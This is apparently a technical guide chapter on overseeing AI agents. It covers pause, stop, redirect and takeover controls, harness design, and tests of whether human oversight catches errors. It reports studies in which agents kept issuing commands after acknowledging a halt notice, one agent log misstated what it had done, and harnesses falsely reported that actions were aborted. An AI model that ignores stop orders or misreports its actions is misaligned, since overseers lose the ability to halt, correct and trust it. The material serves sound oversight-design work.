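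When the agent goes ahead without asking, it should state its assumption where the manager will see it. If the manager notices a wrong assumption early, the rework might take 10 minutes instead of 40. Even with a 30 per cent chance of error, acting would then lead to 3 minutes of rework on average, less than the 5 minutes for a question, so stating the assumption can make asking unnecessary. But this saves time only if someone reads the note, and in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a list of assumptions did not make people meaningfully more accurate at finding errors.

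A person's answer to a clarifying question must never count as permission for a critical action. The harness should therefore store answers and approvals separately, and the deletion tool should accept only an approval for the exact list of items to be deleted.

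## Stopping, redirecting or taking over a running agent

The manager has approved the text and the address list, and the agent is now sending 700 emails. The next approval request isn't due until the deletion, 30 days later. If the emails give the wrong closing date, the agent has no reason to ask about it, and no rule in the harness will catch the mistake. The commander's role is to step in without being asked, which works only if the harness can carry out the commander's orders.

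### Four commands

A commander may want four different things, and a single "Stop" button can't provide them all.

| Command | What happens to the run | What the harness must do | In the account example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Work halts and can continue from the same point | Start no new tool calls or model requests, and save the state | Hold the remaining emails while the manager checks the date |
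| Stop | The run ends | End running tools and helper agents, withdraw open approval requests, and record what took effect | Abandon the clean-up |
| Redirect | The run continues with a new goal or new limits | Pause, change the permissions to match, and have the model plan again | Leave business customers out |
| Take over | A person does part of the work and hands it back | Keep the agent away from that work until the hand-back | The manager corrects the address list by hand |

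A pause is hardest to apply to a tool that is already running. If one tool call sends all 700 emails, the harness can only let the call finish or end it. A builder has to split the mailing into small calls to make a pause possible.

A pause may also miss actions that run in parallel, as with the Strands hook. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks. Five of them can ask for approval before an action, and in all five a parallel action could go ahead during the pause. When language models ran the workflows, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It didn't happen in more ordinary customer-service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time.

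A stop has to reach any helper agents that the main agent has started for parts of the job. It also has to withdraw any open approval request, or somebody might approve it an hour later. Joshi's harness passed tests on both points, but it reports a withdrawn request to the model as "denied, do not retry". If someone later resumes the work, the model may treat the action as refused when nobody had decided on it. Joshi recommends separate messages for actions that nobody refused, that did not run and that did not finish.

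Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that ending an agent can discard unfinished plans and knowledge it has gathered, and calls for ways to save them. With a saved record, the next agent in the account run wouldn't have to work out again which customers use the app.

### Why a stop must not depend on the model

A model can ignore a message to stop, just as it can ignore an instruction to ask first. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested such messages on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini during a routine server check. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in 20 runs and as a message in the conversation in another 20.

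None of the 40 runs stopped. The agents issued about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the command output, and when it came as a message, they acknowledged it every time but carried on.

Ignoring an instruction in a tool's output can be sensible, because attackers plant instructions there, but that doesn't explain why the agents also ignored the direct message. Munirathinam suggests that the drive to finish the task competes with the instruction to halt. This might also explain why the models that Deng and colleagues tested obeyed every rejection, since a rejection rules out one action without ending the task.

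The result varies by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs on the same task. All three models are old, the samples are small and the server check was harmless, so a current model might well do better. But a company would have to repeat the test for every new model. When Munirathinam had the harness end the loop as soon as the notice appeared, all 120 runs across six models stopped, as expected, because ordinary code ended them.

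The stop button should act on the harness directly rather than send a chat message. In the OpenClaw case, messages from the owner's phone didn't stop the deletions.

### Tool calls already under way

Ending the loop prevents the next tool call but may not affect the current one. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers and the power supply. Different firms often control these places, and a halt at one can leave the others working. If the model's provider cuts off the agent, a mailing service may still send the emails it has already accepted. If the company blocks one tool, the agent's program may retry or find another route.

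Even within one computer, a harness can report a stop that hasn't happened. Joshi tried three times to interrupt a 30-second command in one mode of his harness. Each time, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took effect. A false report is worse than a slow stop because the manager leaves believing the emails have stopped.

Khan found the same fault in several frameworks. By his standard, nothing further from a run may take effect once the person sees that it has stopped. These frameworks run a tool in a separate thread, a part of the program that can continue independently. When the run was cancelled, the thread kept working and its action still took effect. Time limits failed similarly, as some frameworks reported that time had run out and the action went through afterwards. One framework avoids this problem because it doesn't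 allow a time limit on a tool that it can't cancel.

Khan used small scripted workflows without a model, so his tests show that the faults exist but not how often companies encounter them. His remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through and that blocks all further actions from a cancelled run. It prevented every fault he had measured. Like the adapter for deletions, it works only if the agent cannot bypass it.

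A dependable stop would go as follows.

1. The harness blocks new tool calls, model requests and helpers, and shows "stopping".
2. It ends the running tools and cancels anything still waiting in outside services.
3. It withdraws open approval requests.
4. It checks what took effect and reports the result, for example "212 emails sent, 487 not sent, 1 unknown".
5. Only then does it show "stopped".

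### How much happens before the stop takes effect

Suppose an email leaves every 2 seconds. The manager needs 15 seconds to notice the wrong date, and the stop takes another 3. The number of further emails is

(time to notice + time to stop) ÷ time between emails = (15 + 3) ÷ 2 = 9

Making the stop instant would save only two of the nine, because the other seven would leave before the manager noticed anything. The company gains more by helping the manager notice sooner, or by arranging the work so that a delay in noticing does less harm. There are four ways to arrange the work like this.

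Suppose each email an agent writes waits 20 seconds in a queue that the manager can see. If the manager stops the agent 18 seconds after the first wrong email enters the queue, no wrong email is sent. But the delay doesn't help if the manager first hears of the error from a customer, because the customer sees the email only after it has been sent.

With **a rate limit** of one email every 10 seconds, only one more email goes out before the stop. The mailing takes nearly two hours instead of 23 minutes, but that hardly matters for a notice period of 30 days.

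The harness sends emails in batches of five and waits for someone to release the next batch. At most four more emails can go out after the first wrong one, however long the manager takes to respond. Without batches, a manager who was away for ten minutes would return to find about 300 emails sent. Reviewing 140 batches of five would be tedious, so the company could release 5 emails, then 50, then the rest.

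The harness can keep an account deletion reversible for a month by only blocking logins at first, so a customer who complains can get the account back. A sent email can't be reversed, though a correction can repair some of the damage.

The delay and the rate limit both assume that somebody is watching. Batches and reversible steps still help when nobody is.

### Changing the task midway

A redirect is harder for the model than a stop, because the model has to keep the useful part of its work and drop the rest. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark for redirects. It uses 165 tasks on working copies of websites, such as a shop, a forum and a map, and makes three kinds of change to the request while the agent is working.

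- An *addition* supplies a missing requirement, such as "also leave out customers with an open complaint".
- A *revision* corrects a mistake, such as "24 months without a login, not 12".
- A *retraction* removes a requirement, such as "you don't need to keep the resellers".

The change normally came 60 per cent of the way through the agent's original run. For comparison, Zou and colleagues also ran the same models without ever sending them the change, and judged both runs by what the user finally wanted. The table gives the success rates without and with the change, calculated from their case counts.

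| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

The models clearly used the new information, but even the best of them failed almost half the time. The table can't show how many of those failures the interruption caused. An agent that never receives a correction is almost certain to fail, so the lower figures are a minimum. A fairer comparison would have given the agent the complete request at the start, and it would still have failed some of these web tasks.

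Agents took about as many actions to adapt to an addition as they did in the comparison run, but they usually wrote more text. Haiku wrote 44 per cent more on average and Opus 8 per cent more. Much of this came from runs that failed both with and without the change, in which the agents kept replanning without making progress. After a retraction, agents needed fewer actions, and Opus's count fell from about 20 to 12. Most successful runs finished within ten actions of the change, so a redirected agent that is still struggling well after that probably needs checking again.

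Zou and colleagues also conclude that weaker models are worse at handling late changes. This finding is doubtful because their table lists identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek on every website at three of the four points they tested, which looks like a copying error.

Agents that failed typically continued from an outdated state. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from a different place. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated before answering.

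A change can also arrive while the model is still reasoning, before it has acted. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* by interrupting models in three ways as they worked on maths and programming problems. They mainly used three openly available models.

| Interruption | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Answer now | The model continued reasoning inside its answer, which could be up to ten times longer than usual |
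| Work faster | On hard problems, the model sometimes broke off its reasoning almost at once and answered wrongly |
| The problem has changed | The model doubted the update and continued with the old problem |

Updates late in the reasoning reduced accuracy by up to 60 per cent. One remedy was to add a short passage, written in the model's own voice, saying that it had verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated the loss of accuracy on the easier maths sets but only reduced it on harder maths and programming. A harness that adds such a passage must do so only for real messages from the user, because otherwise it would label an attacker's text as verified.

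These were single problems without tools. Wu and colleagues couldn't run the full test on closed models because their providers don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. A harness that uses such a model has to wait for the reply or discard it. If the goal has changed, discarding it is usually safer, since the reply may contain a tool call that serves the old goal.

### Discarding the stale parts of the plan

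Suppose the manager changes the definition of "inactive" from 12 months without a login to 24, after 300 of the 700 emails have gone out. Only some of the earlier work is still good.

| Work so far | After the change |
|---|---|
| The list of 700 customers | Out of date. The agent must run the query again |
| The backup | Still usable, although it covers more customers than necessary |
| The 400 unsent emails | The harness cancels them and the agent prepares new ones from the new list |
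| The 300 sent emails | Nobody can recall them. The agent must find out who no longer qualifies |
| The manager's approval of the mailing | No longer valid, because it was for the old list |

If 80 of the 300 customers no longer qualify, they have received a false notice that their accounts will close. An agent that only updates its plan will miss them, because the new plan starts from the new list. The agent also has to compare the new goal with what it has already changed, using the email service's records rather than its own account of the run. It can then propose sending the 80 customers a correction, which the manager has to approve like any other mailing.

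### Handing back after a takeover

Suppose the manager pauses the mailing, removes 15 customers from the list and phones two of them. The agent's conversation doesn't record these changes. If the agent continues from that conversation without an update, it may put the 15 back or email the two about something they have already settled.

Chen and colleagues warn that an agent's information about a live system may already be out of date, and that even a short delay can invalidate a check. A takeover may last an hour, so before the agent acts again, the harness should have it reread everything the manager could have changed: the list, the affected customer records, the queue of unsent emails and any open web page. The harness can log the manager's edits and pass them to the agent, but it can't log a phone call. A hand-back form with one box, "What did you do that the system didn't record?", would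 capture such actions.

The agent should then state what it has found and what it will do next. For example, it could say, "You removed 15 customers. I will send the other 385 emails," so the manager has a chance to object before it sends them.

Permissions need as much care as the data. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish a task record that an agent can resume from authority that lasts. The record should survive a takeover, but several permissions should lapse:

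- approvals for actions whose details the person has changed, such as the old address list;
- access that the harness opened only for the takeover;
- the person's own login, if they signed in through the agent's browser;
- "always allow" grants that rested on the earlier plan.

If the manager signs in as an administrator to fix one record and hands the browser back without signing out, the agent can do whatever an administrator can. This is easy to overlook, so the harness should close the administrator session before the agent resumes.

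Takeovers can greatly improve results, as ProSoftArena found with an expert who watched every step. But Zhu and Cai caution against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. The person also has to notice the problem, know how to do the work and be able to hand it back to the agent safely.

### One commander with several agents

A person who commands several agents can't watch them all closely at once. Foster describes oversight at this scale as a problem of deciding which agents deserve scrutiny. Suppose the support lead in the timing calculation checks four runs in turn, for a minute each. If the wrong emails begin just after the lead looks away, three minutes pass before the lead returns to that run. With the same 15 seconds to notice and 3 to stop, 99 wrong emails go out instead of 9.

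Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers who run several coding agents at once for *ParallelPilot*. Most ran two to four agents, most commonly three. They arranged windows side by side and watched for small changes, such as a spinner stopping. Errors and requests for clarification needed the fastest response, but developers also missed these signals most consistently. Some came back to find that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

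The researchers then built a dashboard that shows each agent's status and makes a card blink when an agent needs attention. The dashboard also helps users plan which tasks can run in parallel. Sixteen developers each worked for up to 20 minutes with the dashboard and 20 without it.

| Measure | Without the dashboard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
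| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |

However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They also did not have to review or merge the code, steps that might have revealed what they had missed. The study therefore shows that better alerts let people keep more agents busy, but not that the alerts let people catch more mistakes.

Alerts can also cause the commander to overlook other agents. A blinking "agent has a question" card draws attention to the agent that detected its own problem, and away from the one that is sending the wrong emails without signaling any doubt. For the account run, the useful alerts come from outside the model and flag more bounced emails than expected, several replies within a few minutes, or an unusually long run.

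A critic could object that a stop button mostly reassures the company that installed it, because no one is watching the agent closely enough to use it. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote six to nine times faster than an average adult reads, so even an attentive person can fall behind a single agent. Experienced developers rarely monitor agents in real time anyway.

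The objection is right about continuous watching, so oversight should not rely on it. The harness can pause the run automatically, after the first batch or when bounces pass a set limit, and the person then decides whether it continues. The stop button is still necessary because a customer's complaint may reach the support lead before any rule triggers a pause. But the button can limit the damage only if automatic pauses have kept the run from getting too far ahead.

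Those pauses have to hold the work as well as alert someone to a problem. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 56 per cent of developers accepted malicious code from an agent despite an explicit warning. If the harness holds the next batch of emails until the support lead responds, a missed alert delays the mailing, whereas with an alert alone the emails would keep going out.

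## Testing whether the oversight works

The account run now has a plan review, a tool for asking questions, an approval request before the deletion and a stop button, but having them does little to show that the oversight works. Deng and colleagues found workflows that continued after someone pressed "Reject". Even a working "Reject" button is no use if the manager approves a wrong list or never receives the request.

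Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions. The person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see the danger and choose a remedy, enough control over their own attention and actions to carry it out, and the intention to reduce the risk. A stop button with no effect fails the first condition, and a job too dull to hold anyone's attention fails the third. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing the clean-up this month may fail the fourth by approving a list that looks doubtful.

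These conditions help explain a failure, but they don't give a company anything to measure. To measure its oversight, a company can follow a bad action through the system and see where it gets past the checks.

### The three links

To prevent a bad action, the company needs three things to happen in order.

1. Something flags the action. The model asks, the harness holds the call, or an alarm or complaint alerts the person.
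2. The person recognises the problem and decides to stop or correct it.
3. The correction takes effect before the harm does.

Suppose 90 per cent of bad actions are flagged, a person tries to stop 85 per cent of those, and 95 per cent of those attempts succeed. The company then prevents 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.727, or about 73 per cent of bad actions, even though each step works at least 85 per cent of the time.

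| Link | Success rate | Bad actions that get past here, per 1,000 | Share prevented if this link never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | 90% | 100 | 80.8% |
| Recognition | 85% | 135 | 85.5% |
| Correction in time | 95% | 38 | 76.5% |

Raising any of the three rates by one percentage point prevents about 8 more bad actions per 1,000. The company should therefore start with the rate that is easiest to raise, even if that isn't recognition, which has the most room for improvement. A developer may be able to make the stop faster in an afternoon, while training a reviewer to be better informed may take months.

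The links also affect one another. If the company raises flagging to 98 per cent by asking about far more actions, and approval fatigue then lowers recognition to 75 per cent, it prevents only about 70 per cent. The company has to measure the flagging rate by testing the rules and the model together, because both may catch the same calls.

Each kind of action needs its own score, because a run with hundreds of wrong labels and three wrong deletions could score well overall even if all three deletions went through.

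### A test procedure

1. For each oversight task, write cases that contain a known error and matching cases that don't. Past incidents are a good source, because people who invent errors tend to choose ones they already know to look for.
2. Run the agent on a copy of the data, several times per case, and log whether anything pauses it.
3. Plant requests with known errors among the reviewer's routine requests, and log the decisions.
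4. Refuse, change and stop actions at different moments, and check what took effect.
5. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the harness.

| Oversight task | Case with an error | Matching case | Right response to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The backup comes after the deletion | The backup comes first | The manager changes the order |
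| Confirming the deletion | Ten customers on the list paid last week | Nobody on the list has paid | The manager refuses or removes the ten |
| Settling an ambiguity | "Close the old accounts" | "Close accounts with no login or payment for 24 months" | The agent asks before it contacts anyone |
| Stopping the run | The closing date is wrong from the third email on | Every date is right | The support lead stops the mailing |

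Step 2 needs several runs per case, because a model that asks about "old accounts" in one run may guess in another. Zhu and Cai point to a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which agents that sometimes completed a task were much less reliable when they had to complete it in every repeated trial.

For step 3, the harness has to keep planted requests away from live data, so that a mistaken approval deletes nothing. The reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. Planted errors should also be rare. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' approval study were unsafe, which gave people more reason to stay alert than they would have at work. If one request in 50 is a planted error and the manager sees 50 a day, collecting 40 results takes 40 working days. A deletion list comes up only a few times a year, so the company has to test that review in a drill with old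 lists and accept that the manager will be more careful than usual.

In step 4, the tester should check the database and the email service, not the agent's account of what it did. In the first of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent's log recorded three items in a shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the log.

The company should record six things:

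- missed interrupts, the share of bad actions that ran without any pause;
- needless interrupts, the share of error-free cases in which the agent stopped to ask about something it already knew or had permission to do;
- the catch rate, the share of planted errors that the person stopped or corrected;
- wrong refusals, the share of good requests that the person turned down;
- decision time, from the moment the request appears to the answer;
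- recovery, the share of corrections that took effect in time and how long the run needed to get back on course.

The catch rate is misleading on its own, because a reviewer who refuses everything scores 100 per cent.

Zhu and Cai argue that a test result belongs to the whole configured system, which includes the model, the harness, the environment and whoever delegates the task. On that view, a harness change is a reason to retest even if the model is the same. For example, an update that summarises conversations sooner could drop the manager's definition of "inactive". For the same reason, a supplier's test results can't replace the company's own.

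### Reading the results

Suppose the manager catches 34 of 40 planted errors, or 85 per cent. With so few cases, the true catch rate is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 71 to 93 per cent. If the other two links in the chain stay at 90 and 95 per cent, the company could be preventing between 61 and 79 per cent of bad actions.

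Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side would take around 200 planted errors. A small test can't detect a modest change either. If the manager catches 30 of 40 errors after a harness update, the catch rate has fallen from 85 to 75 per cent, but chance could easily explain the difference, so the company would need more cases before blaming the update.

The six errors the manager missed may be more useful than the percentage. If the manager caught only four of the ten errors that involved a reseller but all 30 of the others, the company could add the number of accounts per reseller to the request and then test that kind of error again.

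The interval also accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It applies to real errors only if the planted ones resemble them, and a test full of obvious mistakes would give a high catch rate with a misleadingly narrow interval. If one person made all 40 decisions, the result applies only to that person, not to a colleague who fills in.

### What simulated users can test

Language models can play the human in a test, which makes large tests affordable. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *HAS-BENCH* on 397 tasks in coding, research, bargaining, and customer service for a shop, a telecoms company and an airline. They adapted the tasks from earlier benchmarks so that the simulated human had something to contribute.

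The benchmark separates three channels. In *clarification*, the human supplies missing information. In *feedback*, the human judges an existing plan or draft. In *control*, the human approves, blocks or takes over an action. Either the human or the agent can start any of them.

Wu and colleagues defined five levels of human participation and compared three of them. At the lowest, the agent works alone. In an "equal partnership", the agent can use all three channels and the human mostly responds. At the "agent-assisted" level, the human also volunteers information, which in this test happened once, at a fixed point. The table shows the average share of tasks completed at the first two of these levels, calculated from the results for the six fields.

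| Model | Alone | Equal partnership |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | under 1% | under 1% |

The simulated human helped most of the models, but an agent has to be able to use the help. Llama consulted the human often on coding tasks and still solved almost none of them. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem on research tasks. It usually delivered a proposal but rarely involved the human, and it never met the standard. All five models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

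Wu and colleagues tested unrequested information only with GPT-4.1, on coding and research. The information raised the success rate from 52 to 64 per cent on coding and from 67 to 70 per cent on research. With it, the agent completed 27 tasks that had failed in the equal partnership but failed 13 that had succeeded. In a model's analysis of those 13 failures, seven came from information sent too early and six from redundant or distracting information. A commander who sends the agent remarks during a run, even to help, can therefore cause it to fail.

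The benchmark also sorts its tasks into six problem patterns, based on why the agent needs a human. Wu and colleagues switched on each channel separately to find out which patterns it suits. For the first five patterns, the table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4.1 failed alone but solved with the channel. For the sixth, it shows the share of tasks in which the agent took no protected action without approval.

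| Problem pattern | What the human contributes | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetry | A fact the agent can't see | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| Latent constraint | A requirement nobody stated | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Multi-stakeholder specification | The wishes of several people | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Iterative verification | A check on each draft | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
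| Dynamic goal revision | A change of goal during the run | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |
| Safety-critical authorisation | Permission for a risky action | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |

Clarification worked best when something was missing from the start, and feedback worked best when a draft needed repair. This fits the distinction between clarifying questions and approval requests. But the groups are small. The percentages for dynamic goal revision are consistent with a group of nine failed tasks, so one task would change the result by 11 percentage points.

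The last row needs more caution because the 100 per cent is partly a product of the set-up. Without the control channel nobody could approve anything, so every protected action counted as unauthorised. Any approval also counts, even a mistaken one, so the measure tests whether the system asked for permission (the flagging link), not whether the approver recognised a bad request.

Simulated users can also differ greatly. GPT-4.1 completed 15 per cent of a set of 60 tasks alone. Help from a simulated user raised that to between 27 and 40 per cent, depending on which of four models played the human. When Wu and colleagues changed only the simulated person's manner, for example from cooperative to adversarial, success in bargaining varied by 63 percentage points.

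Four human reviewers checked a sample of 79 scenarios and judged 91 per cent of them realistic and usable. This is evidence that the tasks are of good quality, but not that the simulated people behave as real people would, which Wu and colleagues treat as a separate question.

A simulated user works well for testing the first and third links. It can answer the same question a thousand times, so a company can count how often its agent asks and whether it uses the answer. A script that always returns "no" is enough to test how the agent handles a refusal. But only tests with real people can show whether a busy manager would notice ten paying customers in a list of 571.

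### What real people catch

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, which used Magentic-UI, one task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer.

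The third study is the closest to a planted-error test. Each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, to questions that required web research. Participants saw the agent's ordinary record of steps and screenshots for every answer, and for four of the answers they also saw a list of requirements and assumptions linked to the evidence. The counts below are calculated from the study's reported averages.

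| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, but only because participants accepted more correct answers. The catch rate stayed at 54 per cent. With that rate in the invented chain, the company would prevent 46 per cent of bad actions instead of 73 per cent. Unlike a busy manager, the participants had no other job than judging the answers, and they could search the web to check them. But they knew less about the questions than a manager knows about the company's customers.

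The second study suggests why people miss errors. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process and 65 per cent with a display of requirements and assumptions. The two displays came with different tasks, so the gap may have other causes. It is still a reason to design approval requests around the result, such as who is on the list, rather than the steps that produced it.

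The lists showed a requirement as met when the agent's record claimed it was, even if the claim was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks added to the false confidence. This weakness matters for any approval screen and is another reason for the harness, not the model, to fill in the facts in an approval request.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested supervision under harder conditions in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. The study had 22 participants and 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern. Every participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight by watching a recording. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping the task as disagreement.

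Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows that people avoided the manipulation more often with supervision in only ten. They avoided it less often in two, and in the other four they avoided it every time under both conditions.

Even the ten improvements don't all reflect good supervision. When the researchers earlier tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The human's contribution is clearest in those five.

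| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusing wording | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

On average, the supervisors avoided these five 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people working alone. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so the individual rows are very uncertain. The average suggests that a second look helps, but also that people let through nearly half of the manipulations that the agent flagged as uncertain.

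The supervisors often skipped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, rather than because they had seen the trick. When asked, they said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen. A manager checking the closure list could likewise study only the login table the agent chose, without asking what other tables exist.

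A planted-error test needs to record the reviewer's reason as well as the decision. A manager who refuses a list containing the planted error because the request came at a bad time has stopped the error without recognising it, and might approve the same list the next day.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

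- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

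The first three abilities support recognition, and the last two support correction. But Article 14 doesn't require reviewers to catch any minimum share of errors, and reviewers who are aware of automation bias can still be affected by it. A company could train its reviewers, install a stop button and still miss half the errors. Sterz and colleagues describe critics who fear that oversight of this kind mainly makes flawed systems look legitimate. A company could use a planted-error test to find out whether that criticism applies to its own oversight.

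A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that closes a shop's inactive accounts would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides who gets credit would.

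### Acceptance checklist

Before the account agent works on live data, the company should be able to confirm each of these points from a test.

| Link | Accept the system only if |
|---|---|
| Flagging | A deletion call pauses by every available route, even when the model asks nothing first |
| Flagging | The company has counted missed and needless interrupts for each oversight task, with the current model and harness |
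| Recognition | Each request goes to a named person who can judge it and has the authority to refuse, and to a deputy when that person is away |
| Recognition | The people who will do the job have found enough planted errors, and the lower end of the interval is acceptable as well as the average |
| Correction | After a refusal, a stop or a missed deadline, the database and email service show that nothing further happened |
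| Correction | After a change to the list, the agent drops the old list and finds the customers it has already emailed by mistake |
| Whole chain | The share of bad actions prevented meets a limit that the company set before the test, separately for emails and deletions |
| Whole chain | Somebody is responsible for repeating the tests and knows which changes call for it |

If the deletion fails any of these points, the agent can still prepare the list, and a person can delete the accounts.
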